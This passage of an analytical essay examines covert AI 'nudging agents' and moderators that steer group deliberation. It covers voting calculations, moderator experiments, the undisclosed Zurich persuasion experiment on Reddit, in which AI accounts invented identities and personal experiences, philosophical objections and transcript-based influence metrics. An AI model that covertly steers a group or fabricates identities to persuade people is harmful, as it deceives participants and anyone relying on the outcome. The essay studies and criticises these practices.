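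The calculation also assumes that agents copy right and wrong answers equally often. If they copied a correct answer with probability 0.5 but a wrong one with probability 0.2, a nudging agent that was right 70% of the time would raise the group's accuracy to 86.5%. Agents that are easy to persuade of anything, as in many of the experiments with covert persuaders, don't resist wrong answers in this way.

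The conclusion reverses for questions that mislead most agents. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, a plain vote is right 31.7% of the time. A nudging agent that picks its answer by coin flip raises accuracy to 44.7% at a copying probability of 0.5, because it weakens the group's shared error. Hidden-profile tasks can work this way because the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. With more than two options, the correct answer can win with only two of five votes, so 83.7% becomes a minimum and the break-even point changes.

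Even a nudging agent that helps may be a poor use of a reliable model. If the agent is right 85% of the time and each voter copies it with probability 0.5, the group is right 86.3% of the time. If the five voters instead vote independently and the designer openly counts the agent's answer as two extra votes, the group is right 90.3% of the time. The weighted vote does better because it keeps the information that voters lose when they copy the agent. This comparison again assumes independent mistakes, and it requires measuring the agent's reliability in advance, which is difficult on policy questions without a verified answer.

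### Steering with true statements

A nudging agent can also mislead a group without making any false statements. The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge knows this and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

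Although the prosecutor reports every result truthfully and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works, convictions double from 30% to 60%. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone without hearing evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

A covert nudging agent has even more freedom, because the group doesn't know the agent is selecting facts. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the same test twice on each defendant, with independent results, and reports only one result, choosing an incriminating one if there is any. About 47 of the 70 innocent defendants get at least one incriminating result. The judge, who believes there was only one test, convicts about 77 people and is right in only 53 of 100 cases. Every reported result is true, but the judge would do better to ignore the evidence. A judge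 who knew about the second test would put the chance of guilt after an incriminating report at 39% and acquit.

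## Experiments with moderators in groups of people

A moderator can change how people vote by giving true but one-sided reasons. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested this on 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students did not know they were in an experiment. As far as they knew, they were choosing their coursework by majority vote, and the result was binding on the whole class.

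### Moderators with a one-sided script

The students sat in 24 groups of four to six. They discussed for 15 minutes whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper, then voted by secret ballot. In a second discussion, they chose between a single final exam on the whole course and a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures.

Twelve moderators, introduced as graduate students, led the groups. For each discussion, Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned the moderator a neutral script or one that favoured a particular option. A moderator with a one-sided script argued for the option at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their head. To promote the long paper, for example, moderators pointed out that three short papers require three different ideas.

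The table shows how many students preferred the long paper before the first discussion and how many voted for it afterwards.

| Moderator's script | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 41 (19.5%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| For three short papers | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 1 of 34 (2.9%) |
| For the long paper | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |

Compared with neutral moderators, those who argued for the long paper raised its share of the vote by about 20 percentage points, and those who argued for short papers lowered it by 14 points. In the second discussion, support for the popular midterm option was 93.9% with a neutral moderator and 74.1% with one who argued against it. Moderators who argued for the midterm had no clear effect, because almost everyone already wanted it.

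The size of these effects is very uncertain. For the long paper, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 41 points, and it is probably too narrow because Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent. The 32 students who heard arguments for the long paper sat in only about seven groups, and one persuasive student could have swayed a whole group. Still, the votes moved in the moderator's direction in both discussions, which is reasonable evidence that a one-sided moderator can influence a group.

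The experiment cannot separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the reasons that came with it. If a good reason changed the students' minds, some of the shift was ordinary learning. But the professor had already given the whole class the information in the scripts, so the moderators mostly drew attention to one side of it. The question has no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the students chose better or worse.

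Other studies suggest that a moderator's opinions matter more than how actively the moderator intervenes. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found that differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes in a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, as described by Spada and Vreeland. Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared passive and active moderators who kept their views to themselves, but found no robust difference in participants' policy views.

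Moderators outside experiments can do much more than read a script. At budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the two researchers saw moderators interrupt and shout at participants. Some moderators warned that critics of the city government would get no city money for their projects.

### The Habermas Machine

A mediator can influence a group without arguing for an option, because it writes the statements that people are asked to accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine in groups of up to five people. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never talked to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and followed these steps:

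1. Each participant writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for every participant.
4. A ranked voting rule, such as the Schulze method, combines these rankings and selects the best drafts. The participants then rank those themselves.
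5. The participants criticise the winning statement in writing. The system uses their critiques to produce revised statements, which they rank again.
6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose five people rank three drafts about the voting age: lower it to 16 for all elections, lower it for local elections first, or keep it at 18. Two people rank them in that order, and two in the opposite order. The fifth puts the local draft at the top, then the draft for all elections, then no change. Only one person ranks the local draft first, but it wins because it beats each of the others three votes to two in a head-to-head comparison.

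If the first model had never written the local draft, lowering the age for all elections would have won three to two. The model that writes the drafts therefore has considerable power, even if the voting rule treats everyone equally. Tessler and colleagues made sure that the drafts were not identical, but had no mechanism to make them cover the full range of opinions. The predicted rankings can also be wrong, particularly for people who express themselves in ways that were rare in the training data. Participants can correct some of these errors when they rank the drafts and write critiques, but they can only rank the drafts they receive.

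Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and considered them more impartial. The machine also took seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because Tessler and colleagues had trained the second model to predict which statements people would endorse. It also covers only part of a human mediator's work, since the mediators had to write a text that people would accept but did not have to calm an argument or build trust between people in the same room.

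The simulated election contributed most to the Habermas Machine's success. A fairly small, older model trained on participants' preferences made better predictions than a much larger general-purpose model. A chatbot that is only told to find common ground may therefore do worse.

Tessler and colleagues also measured how closely the statements resembled the opinions of the majority and the minority. The first statements reflected each side roughly in proportion to its size, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional weight. This may be because people who disagreed with the first statement had more to criticise. Giving dissenters extra weight makes sense if a statement has to be acceptable to everyone, but it could mislead readers who take the statement as a summary of what most members think. The measure is imperfect, since a good compromise may not resemble anyone's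 original opinion.

Groups were less divided after using the machine, and on some topics different groups moved in the same direction. The shared shifts could mean that one side had better arguments or that the machine's statements were biased towards one side. Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the statements was related to changes in participants' views and found no statistical relationship. The test makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a small one.

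The same team obtained similar results in a replication with a demographically representative sample from the United Kingdom, again using small groups. Later critics have focused more on the format. Sætra (2024), for example, asks what deliberation loses when it is fully digital rather than face to face. Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another, so we can infer little from the results about how a mediator would affect a live conversation.

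### Dividing money between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put AI moderators into live text chats. Their two studies had 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. In groups of three, each person chose alone how to split a budget between three charities, discussed it with the others for five minutes, then chose again. Every group did this three times, each time with a different moderator or none and with three new charities from the experiment's nine.

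The researchers donated $7,200 based on the groups' decisions. Participants knew that groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

In the first study, 68 groups tried three moderators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All had the same short prompt, with instructions to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups had one round without a moderator and two with Gemini, which followed a different strategy each time. As a summarising moderator, it restated people's views and pointed out where they agreed. As a principles-based moderator, it looked for six problems, such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and responded to each in a prescribed way. Under both strategies, Gemini had instructions not to introduce its own ideas.

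The table shows averages from the second study. The agreement score runs from 0 to 100, and inequality is the variance in how many messages each group member sent.

| Measure | No moderator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages by the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
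| Words by the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words by the moderator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of participation | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Felt heard and understood, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy raised agreement significantly, but there was little room for improvement, since the median group reached a perfect score after discussion even without a moderator. The participants also had the same information about the charities, few conflicting interests and an incentive to agree. A moderator might achieve more in groups whose members have private information or a serious conflict.

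### How a moderator shifted the money

Although agreement hardly changed, moderated groups gave less to one charity, the Global Fund for Women. Its average allocation was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based moderator than with no moderator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising moderator. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33.3% each charity would get in an equal three-way split.

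Parisi and colleagues suggest that the moderators caused such shifts by restating unusual proposals. When one person suggests an extreme split and a moderator repeats the numbers, the proposal becomes more prominent and may seem more legitimate. The others may then adjust their figures towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

A chat from the first study illustrates this. One participant had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to an orphans' charity. Another had split everything between the animal charities, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini repeated both proposals with their exact percentages. The first participant then said 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini presented this as a proposed split and asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans' charity. Within a minute, everyone had agreed to give it nothing. All three had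 favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

Moderators can also distort a proposal by mistake. In another chat, GPT-5 mini averaged three people's proposals, but recorded one participant as giving 40% to a rainforest charity when that person had just written "20 for rainforest". The resulting proposal gave the charity 21% instead of the correct 14%. Time ran out before anyone could object.

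There are reasons to treat the overall steering result cautiously. Parisi and colleagues describe it as exploratory, and they did not design the study to measure it. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. But the reported result survives a simple correction for this, because both p-values are below 0.001 and the corrected threshold is about 0.003 (0.05 ÷ 18).

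That correction assumes that each observation is independent. Members of the same group usually ended with almost the same allocation, so a test that counted them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The comparison also used only the final allocations. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women once, so each condition's figures come from different groups, and some of the gap may have existed before the discussions began.

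The evidence for the proposed mechanism is even weaker. Parisi and colleagues point out that shifts were larger for charities whose allocations varied more between people, as would be expected if the moderator amplified unusual proposals. But chance differences between average allocations are also larger when individual allocations vary more. The summarising moderator also produced the smaller shift in allocations to the Global Fund for Women, even though its main job was to restate views.

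In another apparent example, from the first study, Gemini increased allocations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare. But every group in that study had a moderator, so they can only be compared with unmoderated groups from the second study, which had different participants.

### Why people preferred the moderated rounds

Participants in the second study significantly preferred moderated discussions. Those who chose the summarising moderator praised its recaps most often, while those who chose the principles-based one liked its questions. Many also said the moderators made the discussion more inclusive. People who cared more about the allocations were less likely to prefer the unmoderated round.

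The preference for moderated rounds may be weaker than it appears. Two of the three rounds had a moderator, so people choosing at random would pick a moderated round two-thirds of the time. In 239 explanations for preferring the unmoderated round, participants said that the group already agreed. If each explanation came from a different person, at least 35% of the 675 participants preferred that round, slightly more than the third expected by chance.

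People's ratings after each round also barely differed with and without a moderator. Participants felt no more heard with one, and participation was no more equal. Parisi and colleagues call the gap between people's comments and their actual participation an "illusion of inclusion". Judging by the ratings, this illusion appeared mainly when people explained which round they liked best.

The moderators also took up much of the conversation. The summarising moderator wrote more than the three people combined, and in the first study Gemini wrote over four times as much as its group. Some participants complained that it interrupted too often.

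Parisi and colleagues did not include human moderators. They argue that few organisations would pay a professional to lead a five-minute meeting, so having no moderator is the realistic alternative. That is a fair reason for the design, but the results cannot show whether a human moderator would have shifted the money less or made participation more equal.

### Prompts to speak

Some moderators try to change who speaks and leave the arguments to the participants. Stanford University's online deliberation platform, for example, prompts silent participants to join in. Gelauff and colleagues (2023) found that participants rated its automated moderation about as highly as human moderation, including when asked whether the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings do not measure whether the prompts made participation more equal.

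In the charity study, prompts of this kind made no measurable difference. Over 225 discussions, the principles-based moderator chose 251 times to invite quieter members to speak, but inequality in participation was almost the same as without a moderator. Participation was already fairly equal without one. Each person sent five messages on average, and a variance of 2.22 means that members typically differed from their group's average by only one or two messages. Prompts might help more in larger groups or longer discussions.

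If such prompts do work, they can also change the decision. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular long paper by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator who argued for it. Students who preferred the long paper may have been more willing to say so when their turn came. The rule had no significant effect in the second discussion, where even fewer students held the minority view. A procedurally neutral rule like this one still affects the outcome if it brings out reasons that the group would otherwise have missed.

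### AI participants with no special role

An AI agent can influence a group without being a moderator or a nudging agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a description game in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 people and agents all saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, they worked in random pairs. Each partner described the figure in one sentence without seeing the other's, and both earned more if their descriptions were similar. They then saw each other's sentences and changed partners.

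The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-32B and had no target description. Their prompt contained only an explanation of the game and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The next table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Agents among 24 participants | Final similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
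| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did by themselves, and it settled on human-like descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, people and agents favored different descriptions, and agreement fell. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but on descriptions with words such as "triangle" and "square". Participants in that group were less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with three agents. Agreement was almost the same in these two groups, so measuring only agreement would miss these differences.

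Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to two features. The agents were copies of one model, so they described the figure in similar ways from the beginning, and they changed their wording less than people did. People were generally less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, but more willing to adopt one that was close to what the rest of the group was writing. As the number of agents grew, the group's descriptions were increasingly in the agents' own style.

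To test the role of stubbornness, Chen and colleagues told the eight agents in another group to keep their wording as consistent as possible. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, while the agents gained more influence over the ideas behind the final descriptions. Telling the agents to imitate their partners instead reduced their influence and did not significantly change agreement. A persistent agent can therefore shape a group's shared language while making it harder for the group to agree.

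These results are preliminary. Only 127 people took part across all versions of the experiment and, judging by their numbers, each version ran with a single group. Groups that develop a shared description can settle on very different ones by chance, so another group with eight agents might have agreed much more. The group with 18 agents included only six people. All groups described the same figure, and nearly all the agents used the same model.

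The game also differs from deliberation because the participants gave no reasons and had no stake in which description won. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, unlike the people in an undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit. In both the game and the charity study, what a group settled on changed in a way that was not visible in its level of agreement.

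## Is covert steering compatible with honest deliberation?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators, although the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. A user who changes their mind gives the persuasive commenter a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of successful arguments.

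### The Reddit experiment

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that 33 accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. For each post, language models produced 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a tournament, and that reply appeared after a random delay. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers at least reviewed the comments before they were posted.

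Some replies were generic. For others, a model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so the reply could target them. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The agents had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations. They posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

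The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators informed the community on 26 April. Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", but by their own account it had ended before anyone could object. The researchers instead decided not to publish the results, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

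eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email to the moderators in which the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the moderators' reply that OpenAI had already studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who had not consented. This weakens the claim that the experiment was necessary, although downloaded data can't show how a live user would respond to a new argument.

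The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). But according to Notebookcheck, the moderators accused the researchers of switching from approved values-based arguments to unapproved personalised ones. The study's leader received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called the experiment unethical, but defended public-interest experiments conducted openly.

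### What the agents wrote

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used Llama 3.3 70B to label the tactics in each one.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with the user or correcting them | 93.3% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Agreeing with the user or conceding a point | 72.6% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
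| Referring to a social identity, such as the user's politics | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity for the commenter | 42.9% |
| Claiming formal credentials | 3.9% |

The agents' claims of personal experience are the clearest case of deception, because the experiences were invented and readers could not easily check them. A reader can look up a report but has to take a stranger's word for a personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the agents claimed authority and disagreed much more often than people on the forum do. Their figures for people come from other studies, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

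They also looked for cues that encourage readers to rely on mental shortcuts. The most common, in 43.8% of comments, was a vivid example offered as evidence of how often something happens. In their summary, they single out confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but they found it in only 24.4% of comments.

Each account reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas. The released data don't list the model or condition that produced each comment, so readers can't use them to check whether personalised replies persuaded more people.

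### The case for a hidden agent

A nudging agent among language models is easier to defend because it deceives no Reddit users. A designer could argue that a well-informed advocate helps the group find better answers, and that if the other agents know about its assignment, they may dismiss its arguments or adopt its answer without checking. The designer could add that hiding the assignment wrongs nobody, because the other participants are programs.

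Better answers matter, but covert steering works for any target. A designer can replace "raised buildings only" with "no change" in the prompt without changing anything else. Agents often accept wrong targets too, and hiding the steering makes the designer's choice harder to check.

Chen and colleagues' description game gives some support to the worry about disclosure, because people were less willing to adopt wording that they thought an AI had written. By contrast, several models that Cherep and colleagues tested seemed to accept a default every time. Even so, participants can give a source the right weight only if they know what it is.

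Suppose an agent considers two answers equally likely. It then hears from two participants who work independently and are each right 70% of the time. If both favour the same answer, the agent should raise its confidence in that answer to

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

If one of them is really a nudging agent with a randomly chosen target, its support adds no information and the right figure is 70%, but if its target always comes from a reliable answer key, the right figure is 100%. An agent that doesn't know about the assignment will settle on 84.5% in both cases. It can still judge the arguments, but it can't tell how much weight to give the other participant's support.

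The software can also prevent blind agreement without hiding anything. For example, it could ask all agents to commit to an answer with reasons before it reveals the advocate's view.

Even if language models can't be wronged, covert steering can mislead the people who read the results. Suppose a city council receives a transcript in which agents representing a non-profit, a company and a government body all come to support "no change". The council would reasonably conclude that this option had survived objections from three different perspectives. It would not know that a fourth agent had instructions to bring about that result. The real non-profit could also complain that an agent speaking in its name had given in to undisclosed pressure.

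If all the participants are language models, the designer can solve the council's problem without telling them anything, by attaching a note for readers to the transcript that identifies the nudging agent and its target. When people take part in the discussion, the steering deceives them too, and a note to readers doesn't help them.

### Hidden aims and sincere speech

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers one way to explain what is wrong with a hidden assignment. He distinguished communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to influence others to achieve their own ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that the statement is true, that it is appropriate under shared norms, and that they mean it sincerely. The speaker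 also implicitly promises to give reasons if asked, and the listener is free to reject any of these claims.

Strategic action can be open, as when someone offers a reward or makes a threat. Legewie, in *Interpreting Text and Image*, also describes a concealed form, in which someone only pretends to seek an understanding. A nudging agent acts in this concealed way. If it points out that raised buildings need inspections, the statement may be true and appropriate, but the agent is not sincerely trying to work out the best policy. If the others reject its argument, it will try another one for the same target.

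In a passage quoted in *Systematically Distorted Communication* (Gross, 2010), Habermas also distinguishes manipulation, where speakers mislead others about their own aims, from self-deception, where speakers wrongly believe that they are seeking an understanding. A moderator whose summaries accidentally favour the majority is closer to self-deception, although it is unclear whether a language model can deceive itself. Such a moderator misleads the group, as a nudging agent does, but only the nudging agent's designer planned it.

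Critics have challenged much of this theory. Several object that strategic action need not be selfish and can involve stable cooperation. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff rejects all of Habermas's arguments that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, while Joseph Heath defends a version of that claim. A nudging agent could have a target that is good for the group. The complaint about sincerity would still apply, because it depends on the other participants having a false belief about what the agent is doing.

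The theory does not rule out advocates either. Habermas once defined communicative action as aiming only at understanding, but his later definition allows speakers to pursue further goals through it. A company that is open about wanting to build on the coast can therefore take part honestly, as long as it gives reasons and responds to the others' objections.

One could reply that real deliberation is full of insincere speakers and works anyway. The political theorist Jon Elster even sees a benefit in what he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Politicians who speak in public have to hide their self-interest behind impartial arguments. Abandoning these arguments later would look opportunistic, so they may end up acting on them or even believing them.

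The evidence for this effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) cites Daniel Naurin's finding that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Even if Elster is right about politicians, his mechanism depends on an audience that remembers what a speaker said. A nudging agent can argue for a ban in one debate and against it in the next, under a different name, without anyone noticing the inconsistency.

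### Could the designer announce it?

Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a related principle from John Rawls, which rules out any government policy that officials could not or would not defend publicly. They argue that exposure of such a policy would embarrass the government and, more importantly, that a government that breaks this rule fails to respect its citizens and treats them as tools.

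Sunstein has also argued that nudges are generally transparent. Someone automatically enrolled in a pension plan can find out what the default is and decline it. The usual defence of nudges doesn't cover nudging agents, because participants who don't know about an agent's assignment can't decline its influence.

The publicity test is hard to apply because the result depends on how specifically someone states the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. The police can't announce the date without ruining the operation, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. Similarly, a designer can't reveal that the tourism agency is arguing for an assigned answer without changing the experiment, but could announce that some debates on the platform include an agent with a hidden assignment.

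The legal philosopher David Luban suggests separating the two cases by looking at why a plan would fail if it were announced. The failure is a sign of injustice only if the people who would cause it have morally good grounds for doing so. Criminals who hide from a raid have no such grounds, but participants who give less weight to a planted advocate do, because they are correcting for a source that selected its arguments in advance.

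A general announcement would be an improvement, but participants who know that anyone might have a hidden assignment may distrust honest members who hold an unusual view. Some principles would also remain hard to defend even in general terms, such as a council's policy of secretly steering public consultations towards the result it wants.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended the opposite position. He argued that an action may be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known, because ordinary people might copy it in the wrong circumstances. He added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A designer could use the same reasoning to justify covert steering that leads to better decisions. But then nobody outside the project could check whether the decisions were better, and secrecy would protect a designer with bad judgement as much as one with good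 judgement.

Not all secrecy harms deliberation. James Madison thought that members of the American Constitutional Convention in 1787 could change their minds more easily because they met behind closed doors and had not committed themselves in public. Closed doors hide a discussion from outsiders without misleading the participants about what kind of discussion they are having.

### Interference for somebody's own good

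The most direct philosophical defence of covert steering comes from work on epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiry without their consent to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with examples such as a judge who withholds evidence that jurors would probably misinterpret, which makes them more likely to reach the right verdict.

Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, shows that the practice can take other forms, such as changing the order in which people receive evidence or giving them evidence they didn't want. She treats interference as a matter of degree. Telling somebody an unwanted fact is a mild case, while sharing some facts and purposely leaving out others is more serious. A nudging agent does this more serious kind whenever it mentions only the facts that support its target.

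Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends epistemic paternalism under two conditions. One is that the reasons concerning people's beliefs align with the other reasons that bear on the case, for example because both permit the interference. Suppose a council hides an agent in residents' discussion to steer them towards a correct belief about flood risk. Their beliefs may improve, but the council also has reasons to respect their right to an open consultation. If those reasons forbid the interference, the condition is not met.

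Motives are another difficulty. Jackson argues that people rarely interfere purely to improve someone's beliefs. A judge mainly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted, and might not withhold evidence if false beliefs served that goal better. The sponsor of a policy debate usually cares about the policy too, and can easily mistake agreement with its own view for an improvement in others' beliefs.

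The comparison with a judge also leaves out a trial's protections. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude, and a higher court can review the decision. A judge also doesn't place an actor among the jurors to argue for a verdict. Goldman accepted that the justification depends on who has control, how far that control extends and what rights citizens have.

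Epistemic paternalism is easier to defend when it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. For example, a moderator could hide the vote count in the first round so that agents don't just follow the majority. Hiding the count withholds relevant information, but it applies the same rule to every option, and the moderator can explain it in advance. It may still affect the result, as other procedural rules do.

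Paternalism hardly applies to a group of language models. The designer interferes to get a better answer for the user and has no obvious reason to care whether the agents hold true beliefs for their own sake. The designer therefore needs to justify how the interference affects the people who rely on the answer.

### The ground-truth dilemma

Even a well-intentioned designer has to choose an answer to steer the group toward. If the designer already knows the right answer, neither deliberation nor covert steering is needed to find it. Otherwise, the nudging agent may push the group toward a wrong answer, so covert steering can't guarantee that the group finds the truth.

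More knowledge alone would not settle a policy question. Whether a city should ban coastal development depends partly on what its residents want and which risks they accept, and discussion is one way to find out. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes a broader claim that democracy is far better than even the best-intentioned experts at discovering people's real interests. That may be too optimistic, since groups often fail to share what their members know. But that failure is a reason to improve the discussion rather than choose its result in advance.

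The dilemma overlooks that knowledge comes in degrees. A designer may have a flood forecast that is uncertain but much better than the group's own guesses. This doesn't support concealment, because an uncertain forecast is most useful when the group knows how often similar forecasts were right. In the calculations with copying voters, an advocate that is right 70% of the time can lower the accuracy of a group that does better than that on its own.

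Another objection is that deliberation can help people accept a decision even when experts already know the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which courts aim at peace but let people believe that they aim at justice, because people accept just decisions more readily. A hidden nudging agent could likewise gain residents' support for the policy by letting them believe that a fair discussion had produced it, but they might withdraw that support once they learned that it hadn't.

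### Training, teaching and tests

The dilemma doesn't apply when the discussion has a purpose other than finding the answer. For example, a developer who trains agents on solved mathematics problems already knows the answers, but wants the agents to learn to handle new problems. Hiding the nudging agent's assignment makes sense here, because agents that could identify the nudging agent might learn to react to its role instead of checking its argument.

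Teachers also know answers that their students still have to work out. The philosopher Emma Bullock, a critic of epistemic paternalism, gives the example of teaching Newtonian physics before quantum mechanics, although the older theory is strictly false. A teacher could similarly ask one student to defend a mistaken view without telling the class. Students may have consented to some of this by enrolling, as Jackson suggests in a related case, and the teacher can reveal the exercise afterwards.

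In a benchmark experiment on how easily agents change their answers, telling them about the nudging agent would change the behaviour under study. Hiding it from language models doesn't mislead readers if the published report explains the setup. Experiments with people also need safeguards for the participants, such as consent to a study that may involve deception and an explanation afterwards. The Reddit researchers did not get consent, and the users learned about the experiment from Reddit moderators.

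A group can also choose its own target. A commenter on the Crooked Timber post argues that nudging can help people overcome weakness of will and act on their own choices. For example, a committee that has set a budget limit could ask an agent to argue for the limit whenever members are tempted to exceed it. The members would know the target and could change it.

In all of these cases, nobody has to treat the steered discussion as independent evidence for the answer. That changes if someone uses a benchmark result to show how well agents solve problems by themselves, or gives a council a training transcript as policy advice.

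### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decision-making. This ban has applied since February 2025. It covers only distortion that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a hidden agent that slightly shifted a group's donations would probably not violate it.

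Under a separate disclosure rule, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, as originally adopted, set this duty to begin in August 2026.

Both rules protect people, so they may not cover steering among language models alone. A nudging agent that addresses only other agents doesn't directly interact with a person or distort a person's behaviour. The ban on manipulation could apply if somebody used the resulting transcript to mislead a council into a harmful decision. The disclosure rule would help less, even in a discussion with people, because an agent could introduce itself as an AI representing the tourism industry and still hide its instructions to argue for "no change".

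## Measuring and limiting a moderator's influence

A tester can find out how much a moderator steers a group by measuring how the participants' positions change. In their diagnostic study, Pitre and colleagues do this with four scores that software can calculate from a transcript without access to the right answer.

### Four scores for a discussion

In each round *t*, every agent *a* states a stance x_a(t) from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language model reads the question, the discussion so far and the agent's message, then rates from 0 to 1 how well the agent justified its answer. This rating is q_a(t). With A agents and T rounds, the first score is

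engagement = Σ_a Σ_t q_a(t) × |x_a(t) − x_a(t−1)| ÷ [A × (T − 1)]

The sum over *t* starts in round 2. Engagement is the average change of stance per round, with well-justified changes counting for more. Agents score 0 if they never change their stance or never justify the changes they make.

The second score, responsiveness, tests whether agents move towards one another. A change of stance passes the test if

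|x_a(t) − μ(t−1)| < |x_a(t−1) − μ(t−1)|

where μ(t−1) is the average stance of the other agents in the previous round. Pitre and colleagues describe the score as the share of updates that pass, weighted by reasoning quality, but give no formula for the total.

The third score, influence asymmetry, starts from a count for each agent:

I_a = Σ_b Σ_t q_b(t) × [1 if agent b moved closer to x_a(t−1), otherwise 0]

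Dividing each agent's count by the total gives its share of influence, p_a. The score then compares the entropy of these shares, H, with its highest possible value:

asymmetry = 1 − H ÷ log A, where H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a

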